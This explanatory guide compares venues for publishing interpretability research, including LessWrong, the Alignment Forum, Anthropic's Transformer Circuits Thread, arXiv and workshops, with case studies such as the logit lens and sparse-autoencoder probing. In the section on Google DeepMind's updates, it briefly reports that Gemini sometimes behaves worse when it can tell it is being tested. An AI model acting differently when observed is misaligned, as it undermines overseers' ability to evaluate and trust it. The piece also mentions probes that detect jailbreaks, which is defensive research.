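# Where to publish interpretability results: forum posts, lab websites, arXiv and conferences

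## What a publication venue does for an interpretability result

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes and what information it represents. Training a network, such as a language model, produces a huge collection of numbers called weights. Engineers don't choose these numbers one by one, and nobody knows in advance what each one contributes. Researchers can publish their findings in a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, or, if they work at an AI company, in an article on its website. They can also upload a paper to arXiv, the main server for machine-learning papers that have not been refereed, or submit one to a workshop, conference or journal.

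Important interpretability work has appeared in all of these venues, so authors have a real choice. The right venue depends partly on the kind of result they have.

### What an author may have to publish

A language model given the sequence ABABA will probably predict B next. Anyone can observe this behaviour by typing in the sequence, while an interpretability result explains how the model produces it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a study of the field's vocabulary and history, uses this example. Attention heads are responsible for the prediction. These components let a model use earlier tokens (words or fragments of words) while it processes the current one. Some heads locate an earlier occurrence of A. Others attend to the token after it, B, and the model predicts B again. Researchers call these components induction heads.

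In the strict sense, a claim about a mechanism is causal. If certain attention heads produce a model's prediction, then tampering with them should change that prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this as the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability", and observe that many researchers now apply the phrase to any inspection of a model's weights or activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Anyone checking a result needs to know which sense the author intends. For example, finding that a neuron tends to be active on French text shows a correlation, but not that the model uses the neuron to handle French.

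Other authors offer a method, such as the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns to break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each feature on its own. These authors have to persuade readers that the method picks out something the model actually uses, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the causal experiments that would settle this take a lot of resources.

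A negative result reports that something does not work or does not hold. Probing means training a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal states. Several teams found that, without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. These findings cast doubt on much earlier work and could help other researchers avoid repeating it.

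A replication is an independent attempt to reproduce a published result. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2026), a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, opened a special track for replications of up to six pages. They asked for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on models and datasets not used in the original work. They acknowledged that such work is "typically challenging to publish".

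The last kind of result is the partial finding, which is what most researchers have most of the time. Even the explanation of induction heads is partial on the strictest definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two steps are missing: how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another one. An unfinished experiment is also a partial finding. BlackboxNLP accepts work in progress as a two-page abstract, but its full papers are for completed research. Other venues have different rules.

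### Six jobs

Anyone can put a file on a personal website, and the usual explanation of why authors still need a venue comes from the history of journals. Mabe (2009), in *Scholarly Publishing*, credits Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, with combining four functions that journals have kept ever since: registration, dissemination, peer review and an archival record. Priem and Hemminger (2012), in *Decoupling the scholarly journal*, use nearly the same list and collect other writers' additions, including filtration. For interpretability, it helps to count filtering and the collection of corrections as separate functions, which makes six.

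Registration means recording who reported a result and when. Oldenburg's contemporaries did not want to share discoveries without a public record of who made them first, so the journal printed each author's name and the date the manuscript arrived. An arXiv identifier now does much the same. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, the server assigns the identifier when it announces a paper and cannot back-date it, so a paper that moderators hold past the end of a month will carry the later month. A forum post gets a time stamp as soon as it goes up.

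One job of a venue is distribution, which the web has made easy. A LessWrong post is readable immediately. On arXiv, a paper submitted before 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday appears at 20:00 the same day, while one submitted just after the Thursday deadline appears on Sunday evening. arXiv mostly distributes preprints, which *Biomedical publishing* (Sever, 2023) defines as manuscripts that no journal has peer reviewed. These include papers on their way to a conference and papers that their authors will never submit anywhere else.

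Filtering becomes more valuable as distribution gets easier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016. Nobody reads all the submissions in even one large subject area. arXiv's volunteer moderators reject material that is unscholarly or out of scope, and since January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The Alignment Forum is far more selective. Its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of members who can post without review at 50 to 100. Those members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum.

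A venue can filter work by deciding what readers see, and it can certify a particular piece by putting an expert judgement behind it, normally through peer review. In Mabe's account, an editor sends a submission to two or more scholars from the author's own field. They assess whether it is original and methodologically sound, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, how significant those conclusions are, and whether it credits its sources. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The Forum's FAQ also uses "peer review" to describe readers' votes, but voters do not submit a report and have no duty to read to the end.

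Mabe, who defended peer review as an officer of the publishers' trade association, grants that it cannot prove a paper correct or its data honest. His case for it rests on a wide belief among authors and readers that it improves papers. Priem and Hemminger are more critical, and complain of bias, inefficiency and thin empirical support. Peer review is also the expensive part of publishing. In biomedicine, Sever estimates that a rigorously reviewed journal paper costs thousands of dollars and a preprint tens. Much of the difference is staff time, which partly explains why so many venues leave out certification.

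Venues also differ in how they handle errors found after publication. A journal is responsible for amending its articles and for investigating doubts about their integrity. On a forum, readers can object in the comments under the post, and the author can edit the text in reply. arXiv lets authors replace a paper with a new version but gives readers no place to object. Sometimes corrections appear in a different publication. Priem and Hemminger cite *Mathematical Reviews*, which was meant to summarise papers, but whose contributors occasionally used their summaries to point out errors that a journal's referees had missed.

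Finally, a venue can keep a permanent copy that others can cite. arXiv announced that two outside organizations, the archive Portico and the German national library of science and technology, will hold copies of its papers and open them to readers if arXiv no longer can (Library Technology Guides, 2026). A few months later, in July 2026, arXiv left Cornell University and became an independent nonprofit, according to the *latest news* page of its blog. Citations to a post that its author can rewrite, or to an article on a company's website, are less secure.

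No venue does all six jobs well. arXiv dates, distributes and preserves papers but does not certify them. The Alignment Forum distributes posts at once and gathers objections in public, but it has no referees. A conference certifies papers, but an author who relies on it alone waits months for a public date and a first reader. Priem and Hemminger thought the jobs should be separated, with services competing to do each one. They looked at six journals that had tried to referee papers hosted on outside servers, and found that five had gone back to doing everything themselves. Interpretability researchers have something like the separated system anyway, because they use more than one venue for the same result.

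### Archival and non-archival

Whether an author may present the same work at two venues often depends on whether the venues are archival. Acceptance at an archival venue counts as formal publication, so the author can no longer formally publish the paper elsewhere. Non-archival venues don't impose this restriction. BlackboxNLP accepts both kinds of submission. Its archival papers go through double-blind review and appear in the published proceedings. Its non-archival abstracts are left out of the proceedings and may describe work that has already appeared elsewhere.

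The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was entirely non-archival, and invited papers that the main conference had already accepted as well as papers under review at another conference (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Non-archival papers can still be reviewed. Actionable Interpretability, a workshop at the same conference a year earlier, sent its non-archival papers to double-blind review, though authors could not respond to the reviewers. Whether a publication counts as archival also has little to do with whether it is permanently stored. An arXiv preprint has a permanent copy in three places but does not count as an archival publication.

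### The venues at a glance

A conference's main track is its programme of full papers. The leading general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and most workshops are held alongside such a conference. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions all year. The workshop delays in the table are the times from submission deadline to decision in the 2026 calendars of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and BlackboxNLP.

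| Venue | Who may publish | Who checks | Typical delay | What the author gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone with an account | Moderators, for newcomers; then readers | Usually none | Comments, votes and a page the author can edit |
| Alignment Forum | Members; others by submission or promotion | Members and administrators | None for members; up to three days for others | A specialist readership and an automatic copy on LessWrong |
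| Lab website | The lab's researchers and their co-authors | The lab, by its own rules | Whatever the lab decides | Free choice of format, and the lab's name |
| arXiv | Registered authors; newcomers need an endorsement | Moderators, who do not referee | Six hours to about three days, longer if moderators hold the paper | A dated identifier and a permanent copy |
| Non-archival workshop | Anyone with work on the theme | Reviewers, usually with a light process | Five weeks | A poster or talk, and freedom to publish elsewhere |
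| Archival workshop | Anyone with finished work on the theme | Double-blind reviewers | Seven to eight weeks | A paper in the proceedings |
| Conference main track | Anyone with a full paper | Several reviewers and a senior chair | Several months | Formal publication at a selective venue |
| Journal such as TMLR | Anyone, at any time of year | Reviewers and an editor | Weeks to months | Formal publication without a fixed deadline |

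### Two audiences

Choosing a venue means choosing readers. Alignment researchers try to make powerful AI systems act according to human values, and many care about interpretability because they hope to find out what a system is doing before it does harm. The wider machine-learning field includes people who build models, people who study language, and people who are simply curious about how networks work. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno appealed to that curiosity in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 workshop, arguing that anyone who has trained or used a neural network has probably wondered how it works. The previous workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people.

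An author with a partial finding has good reason to seek the alignment audience first. These readers already think the question matters, and posts on their main forum, the AI Alignment Forum, need little polish. The rule of thumb in its FAQ is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, whether or not the Forum accepts it, and Forum staff promise at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection.

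Publishing for the wider field has other benefits, and the most practical is that it helps a researcher's career. Mabe observes that publications are the only research output that institutions can easily count, so committees use them to award grants, posts and promotions. This matters more to a doctoral student who hopes to become a professor than to someone whose employer already reads the Alignment Forum. Researchers in the wider field also know more of the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older tradition of language-model interpretability, argue that newer mechanistic work often reinvents that tradition's methods and rediscovers its findings. They have a stake in that argument, but the point about probing is easy to verify. Critics were already asking for proper baselines in 2019, and a reviewer who remembers this can stop an author from publishing probing results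 without them.

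## Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a discussion site for people who wanted to reason better. In 2018 the team that ran it opened the Alignment Forum. Several websites already carried alignment research, but the team thought none of them suited discussion among specialists.

In their launch notes for the AI Alignment Forum, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and their colleagues wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that the internet allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They offered no measurements to support this prediction. The posts that interpretability researchers have published since then give some evidence about whether it came true.

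### Getting a post onto the sites

LessWrong's moderators read a newcomer's first post or comment and may reject it. The site's guide for new users says they look for a clear introduction, knowledge of what others on the site have already argued, and signs that the author wrote for the site's readers and did not just copy a personal blog entry. LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* explains that they set a higher standard for newcomers who write about AI because so many do. A doctoral student posting a first interpretability result can therefore expect a stricter reading. Rejected submissions go into a public section of the site, and their authors receive one or more standard reasons, some of which LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists. Newcomers who only want to suggest an idea can use the regular open threads, where the standard is much lower.

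Membership of the Alignment Forum is hard to get, and even doing a job in alignment very well isn't enough. Administrators usually offer it only after several existing members are excited about a person's work. They are cautious because members can also promote other people's posts to the Forum. A newcomer can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator notices the post and promotes it. If nobody does, the author can ask the staff to consider it. After promotion, the author keeps control of the text and can answer members' comments on the Forum.

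### Rules on AI-written text

Under rules LessWrong adopted in early 2026, authors must put language model output in a labelled block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors don't need a label for light editing, code, or facts and arguments they found with a model's help and wrote up in their own words. Software scores each post for signs of machine writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold. Established users now face much the same check as new ones, but the rules are stricter for newcomers. A 2025 policy barred newcomers from submitting any AI text, and moderators still warn that they are unlikely to approve a first post made up mostly of labelled blocks.

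The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. An author should be able to explain why they are so confident of a claim, and may not be able to if a model wrote the sentence. This matters for research posts because the comments are often the only review they get.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, objected in the comments. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini model turn the recording into prose, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rules would have required labels on several of Nanda's most widely read posts, and readers might take those labels as a sign of low quality. The moderators replied that they had no objection to lightly edited transcription, and that all of those posts had scored zero on their detector. They were less willing to let authors judge for themselves, because even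 experienced users had often misjudged how much a model had changed their meaning.

### How votes decide who reads a post

A post's readership depends heavily on votes. An upvote means that a reader wants to see more posts like this one, and votes from users with high scores count for more. LessWrong's home page ranks recent posts by weighing their scores against their age, using a formula from the technology site Hacker News. By default, it lists only posts that moderators have judged relevant to the site's main interests and likely to stay useful. Each week the moderators also pick about three posts to "curate" and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, over half of the subscribers open the email.

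None of this measures whether a result is correct. LessWrong has separate votes for quality and agreement on comments, but only quality votes on posts, so a reader who finds a post interesting but wrong has to say so in a comment.

An author with more than 2,000 points can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban people from commenting on them. A public log records deletions and bans, and the commenter gets a private copy of the deleted text, but other readers may never see a deleted objection.

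### The logit lens

nostalgebraist's LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* (2020) is a good example of correction by readers. Its pseudonymous author had found a simple way to look inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its largest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each position in the text as a vector of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers modify in turn. The model then multiplies the final vector by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

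Nostalgebraist's idea was to apply this last step early. If h₁₂ is the vector after layer 12, and we leave aside a normalisation step, then:

- the model's actual prediction is softmax(W h₄₈)
- the logit lens at layer 12 shows softmax(W h₁₂)

The results often looked like sensible guesses. For a passage containing the words "model with 175", GPT-2's earlier layers predicted "million", but its final prediction was a comma. The correct word was "billion". In general, the prediction was fairly good by the middle layers, and the remaining layers refined it.

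Nostalgebraist also made a more surprising claim, that the model discards its input almost at once, so that after a single layer the vector already looks more like the final prediction than like the token it started from. The evidence was a plot of KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, pointed out that KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and that nostalgebraist had compared every layer only with the output. They suggested comparing the layers with the input as well. Nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post and credited both readers. These still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one, and the model preserved some rare words, such as "plasma", well into its later layers.

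One commenter thought that GPT-2 used different matrices at its input and output, which would have undermined the explanation of the method. Nostalgebraist answered with line numbers from OpenAI's code. Another commenter found that a paper on BERT, an older Google language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before the post, and asked people to cite both. Nostalgebraist had written about not having seen the observation elsewhere. A referee who knew the BERT literature might have caught this before publication, but the body of the LessWrong post still doesn't mention the earlier paper.

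A commenter told nostalgebraist that there was a paper in the idea. In a 2021 edit, nostalgebraist linked to tests on more models and to a variant of the method that worked much better on some of them. Other researchers eventually wrote the paper, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which credits the post and describes the method's problems in detail. The logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on two other language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, different layers could represent the same feature in different ways, so applying the final matrix to earlier layers could give misleading results. The paper's solution, the tuned lens, trains a separate adjustment for each layer. LessWrong authors were still linking to the original post in July 2026.

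### Google DeepMind's informal updates

Nostalgebraist posted alone and under a pseudonym, but large laboratories use the sites too. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team began posting progress updates there, modelled on Anthropic's monthly updates. The first update collected short pieces that the team thought would interest other researchers but that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". They included first steps in larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results.

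The second update, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in March 2025, had much larger consequences. It concerned sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features. The team and much of the field had put a lot of work into them. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so the team asked whether autoencoders could help with a practical task.

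The team chose to detect harmful requests, including those with added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which uses all of a model's activations at one layer. They compared it with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would not pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful sentence into capital letters.

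The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing information needed for the task.

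Autoencoders did help the team discover that its harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team cleaned up the data and pointed out that this made the comparison less fair to autoencoders, since the linear probes might otherwise have learned those patterns.

Smith and colleagues decided to move away from basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. They cited negative results from several parallel projects, but didn't say that autoencoders were useless. Experimental results, an opinion about where a field should put its effort, and a change of plan would be an awkward mix in a conference paper. The post's practical advice would also be awkward there, because few referees would call it a contribution, even though it can save another group weeks of work. The team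 had tried several ways to train autoencoders for chat models, found little difference between them, and recommended the easiest, which was to train an existing autoencoder a little more on chat data.

One of those projects became a conference paper that supports the main finding. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both pieces, so the paper is not independent confirmation, but it did pass peer review at ICML. The project also shows the risk of posting early. The group posted preliminary results on the forum a few months before the paper, then described their new results as "substantially more negative" in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, so anyone who had read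 only the first post was left with too favourable a picture.

DeepMind's change of direction lasted. In late 2025 the team published two posts on its new approach, and Nanda (2025) presented the approach the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges methods by measurable tasks connected to safety and has given up the goal of understanding a model completely. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who lead the work they describe, wrote that they believe these decisions have significantly influenced interpretability research outside the company.

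The team published five more informal updates within about a week in June 2026. The first reported that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it can tell it is being tested, because it takes the exercise as a test of strategic skill. The third, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, was about which stage of training makes Gemini safe. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then usually with rewards for good behaviour. The team applied only SFT to versions of two Gemini models that had been through just the first stage, then compared them with the finished products. Their scores on a range of safety tests were remarkably similar, so the later stages seemed to add little. The post is a few paragraphs and a chart, and the team warned that the finding might not hold for other companies'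 models or future versions of Gemini.

Forum posts also let researchers report on a new model while people are still deciding how to use it. In a 2026 post written in a personal capacity, Nanda estimated that the model Astra could do about 7.2 consecutive steps of arithmetic without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for the next best models. A result like this is much less useful if it is published several months later at a conference.

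### Comments as peer review

How well a post is checked depends on who happens to read it, and many posts get little visible checking. The LessWrong page *GDM Interp Progress Updates* collects Google DeepMind's series and lists each post's score and number of comments. Ten days after the first June update appeared, the five updates from that month had between one and seven comments each. The last had a score of 57 but only one comment, so plenty of readers had approved of it and almost none had questioned it in public. The team's statement of its new research philosophy had 39 comments, while the companion post from the same period had one. The team is among the best known in the field, and a newcomer with a technical result can probably expect less checking.

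LessWrong readers have complained that comments on old posts rarely get a reply, and that early comments collect votes and stay above later ones. A comment pointing out a flaw a year later may therefore reach few of the people who believed the original claim.

There is less evidence on whether academics ignore forum posts. The reader who found the BERT paper also guessed that the logit lens post was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked if anyone had figures, but nobody supplied any. Even if the guess is right, an author can't infer from one famous post how an ordinary one will fare. Some researchers treat papers and research posts alike. Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, lists them together on a personal website. But a hiring committee that counts formal publications has no reason to do the same, and an author who needs that credit will have to turn the post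 into a paper.

Defenders of the forum can fairly answer that public comments are faster and more open than private review. Each of the June updates drew at least one comment within ten days, while authors at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop waited five weeks for a decision. Anyone may object, including people no editor would have thought to ask, such as Gurkenglas and algon33. Other readers can see the objection and judge the author's response, whereas a referee's report is often private. Researchers sometimes reply with whole posts. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's new philosophy, broadly agrees with it but argues that the team never explained how researchers would notice that a practical task had stopped tracking the safety goal behind it.

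Commenters can't make an author respond. Under the June post on Gemini's training, a reader asked how the models had scored before supervised fine-tuning. The post's title attributes the result to fine-tuning, but its opening paragraph attributes it to both fine-tuning and the earlier stage, and without those scores nobody can tell how much each contributed. Nobody answered the question in the thread. A journal editor could have refused to publish the result until the authors supplied the comparison.

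## Results published on a lab's own website

The AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site has no journal editor who can delay an article until its authors add a missing comparison. But it grew out of a journal, and two of that journal's editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, later published on the site.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

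Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and others established the journal Distill in March 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. Distill published peer-reviewed machine-learning articles as web pages with interactive diagrams. Its introductory page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, lets readers hover over a diagram to see how a neural network shifts its attention between stored memories, which they couldn't do in a PDF.

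In an early editorial, Distill (2018) described the journal's main service as making unconventional work legitimate, so that people who spent months on an interactive explanation would at least get a journal publication for it. From March 2020 to April 2021, the journal ran the Circuits thread, a series of articles in which Olah and others tried to explain image-recognition networks piece by piece.

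Distill's editors stopped publishing the journal in July 2021. In their farewell note, they admitted that a journal's name had made little difference to how institutions treated such work (Distill, 2021). Open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones ignored them even in Distill. The labour involved was what held authors back. Volunteer editors had spent 50 hours or more on some early submissions, and several of them burned out.

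Running a journal also gave the editors conflicts of interest. They coached authors and then had to decide whether to reject their work. Sometimes they helped so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which is hard to reconcile with judging the work independently. The editors also wrote a fair share of the articles themselves, because few other people had both the scientific and the design skills for a Distill article. Critics saw this as a kind of corruption, so the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

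They recommended self-publication for most papers. They argued that colleagues who read a draft informally are often faster and more useful than referees, because the author has every reason to hurry and the colleagues only want to improve the paper. They also doubted that peer review catches many errors, though their only evidence was their own experience. But they granted that formal review can give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it. Informal review works best for people who already know many experts.

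Anthropic's researchers published the first articles on their website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, in December 2021. They explained on its home page that they would previously have submitted such work to Distill.

### How Anthropic produced one article

In July 2026 the thread published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of nostalgebraist's logit lens. The Jacobian lens multiplies a vector from a middle layer by a matrix J, which approximates what the remaining layers would do, and then applies the model's last step. If we again leave aside a normalisation step, the logit lens's softmax(W h₁₂) at layer 12 becomes softmax(W J₁₂ h₁₂).

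To calculate J₁₂, the team measured how a tiny change in the layer-12 vector alters the final vector at the current token and at later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore lists words that the model is disposed to output at some point, even if not immediately.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers used the lens to swap Claude's internal concept "Spanish" for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, but when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The researchers concluded that Claude has a small set of concepts available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while routine processing happens outside that set. They compared the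 set to the global workspace, which one theory of the human brain uses to explain why we are conscious of only some information.

Anthropic alone decided whether to publish the article. Three colleagues helped review it, the whole interpretability team commented, and 23 outsiders read earlier versions. The article lists who did which part of the work and provides code and prompts for anyone who wants to repeat it. It has more than 80 figures, some of which let readers pick a word and a layer and see what the lens shows there. A conference page limit would have forced most of this material into an appendix or out of the paper.

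Anthropic also invited outside experts to write commentaries, and published them alongside the article. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, wrote one. In May and June 2026 they exchanged several rounds of questions with the team, which was still revising the article, partly in response to them. For example, they asked whether a concept enters Claude's workspace all at once, as the theory predicts for humans, and the team added an analysis of ambiguous inputs. Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, and its later layers settled abruptly on one interpretation. The neuroscientists also thought 25 concepts was a lot for the workspace to hold at a time, since human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis showed that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, and that the workspace held about six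 separate ideas.

A good referee would have asked for the same things, though the answers would probably have taken longer. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could block the article. Dehaene and Naccache also have an obvious interest in a result that extends their own theory to machines. However, four other commentators, three of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, questioned the claim that certain attention heads broadcast the workspace's contents to the rest of the model. They called the evidence inconclusive because the team had reported average scores, which could come from heads that transmit only fragments. If a referee raised such doubts about a conference paper, its readers might never learn of them.

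### Results for a lab meeting

Anthropic also uses the thread for much smaller results. By July 2026 it had published 19 "Circuits Updates", going by the titles in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's feed. These updates contain early ideas and minor findings that the team doesn't expect to turn into papers, and the team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic made a similar request in 2021 about the recorded talks in *Transformer Circuit Videos*, warning that "errors are very possible".

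Updates get some internal checking. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Harish Kamath edited an item that Nick Turner had co-written. In the June edition, Turner edited one of Kamath's. Such editing is quick and friendly, and each editor knows the subject well, but colleagues who edit each other's work are not independent referees.

Anthropic's team also publishes "preliminary notes", which fall between its updates and its full papers. In October 2024 it published one on crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can follow a feature across several layers. A year later, it used a crosscoder with 10 million features as a main tool in a full article. Because of the note, other researchers could start trying the method long before Anthropic had a polished result.

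### Which articles also went to arXiv

In that full article, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to infer a running count of the characters in the line. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, almost all of which fitted into six dimensions. When they replaced the pattern for one count with the pattern for another, the model's predictions of where to break the line changed.

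This paper appeared on the Transformer Circuits thread on October 21, 2025, and on arXiv in January 2026. A footnote calls the arXiv copy an "archival version", meaning a permanent copy rather than a formal publication, and recommends the original for its interactivity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also appeared on the thread in October and on arXiv in January. An article on how Claude represents emotions appeared on both in the same month.

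The workspace article seems to have no arXiv copy. Its suggested citation lists the Transformer Circuits Thread where a journal name would normally go, and other researchers cite the thread this way. However, these citations rely on the company keeping the articles available on its website.

### Reasons for trust and doubt

Many researchers take the thread seriously because of the work already published there, including Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads and its first large study of sparse autoencoders, from 2023. The team can also examine the internals of Claude, which millions of people use. Outsiders can access only the model's inputs and outputs, so they have to rely on Anthropic to learn, for example, how Claude counts characters.

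That dependence is also the best reason for doubt. Lindsey's article tested whether models can notice their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to the model while it was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. To separate a model's ability from its reluctance to talk about itself, Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Anthropic has never released those versions, so outsiders can try the general method on another model but can't repeat this comparison.

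Anthropic also gains commercially if people find Claude impressive. It published a summary for general readers alongside the workspace article, and one critic, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, complained that the line between research and press releases was getting thin. The critic also objected that the Jacobian lens was an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, and that the article was too long for any commentator to answer in a reasonable time. The article explicitly takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. The complaint about length is harder to dismiss. A lab's website has no length limit, so a team can report every control experiment, but few people will check them all.

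A company can also leave things out of what it publishes. Silva, in *Reading*, a set of notes on the thread's 2024 article about Claude 3 Sonnet, pointed out that plots of how sparse autoencoders improve with scale had no units, so it was hard to learn much from them. A referee could have insisted on the numbers or an explanation. Nobody outside Anthropic can see the experiments it chose not to publish. Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the company's work on circuit tracing, discussed the risks of publishing in Latent Space's interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, but the thread's home page gives no rules for what staff may release. Without such rules, readers can't tell whether a gap in the thread means that an idea failed, that nobody tried it, or that the company kept the result to itself.

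Gurnee and Ameisen's team do report some failures. They say they first tried standard tools on the line-break problem and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model does not represent cleanly.

### What outsiders have reproduced

Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on Claude, so they try the method on a model whose internals they can access. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a tiny, one-layer language model. Neel Nanda got the method to work on a model he could access, and helped explain one of the method's failures. Anthropic published his replication as a comment on the article.

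In very wide autoencoders, most features rarely activated and had no obvious meaning, so they wasted most of the network's capacity. Nanda found that the vectors that detect these features all pointed in nearly the same direction, even in autoencoders trained from different random starting points. This suggested that the features were one fault repeated many times rather than many obscure concepts. Anthropic discussed the finding in a later update on the problem.

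In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that lead a model to a particular response. These graphs are hard to check for Claude because there is no known answer to compare them with. The interpretability company Goodfire therefore built the tool for GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 features, and applied it to a mechanism that researchers already understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is valuable because it lets readers compare the method's output with a known answer, though success on a small model would not prove that any given graph of Claude is correct.

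Nanda tested the Jacobian lens too, and the invited commentary on the workspace article includes the results. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. Anthropic had shared a draft of the article in advance, so readers got the article and a replication together.

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
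| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts behind multilingual text | Reproduced |
| Answering questions that need two facts | Ambiguous |
| Planning rhymes in poetry | Not reproduced |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Not reproduced |

The ambiguous result involved questions that take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model should first work out "France" and then "Paris". If the lens had found that intermediate step, swapping "France" should have worked especially well in the layers before the model reached its answer. On Qwen, swapping "Paris" always worked better. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy and that the two concepts were too closely related inside the model. Nanda thought the failures on poetry and arithmetic might be due to mistakes or a weaker model, and still considered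 the core claims replicated. This is reasonable for the lens as a tool, but the evidence that it reveals step-by-step reasoning still comes mainly from Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduced an example, but only on a small open model.

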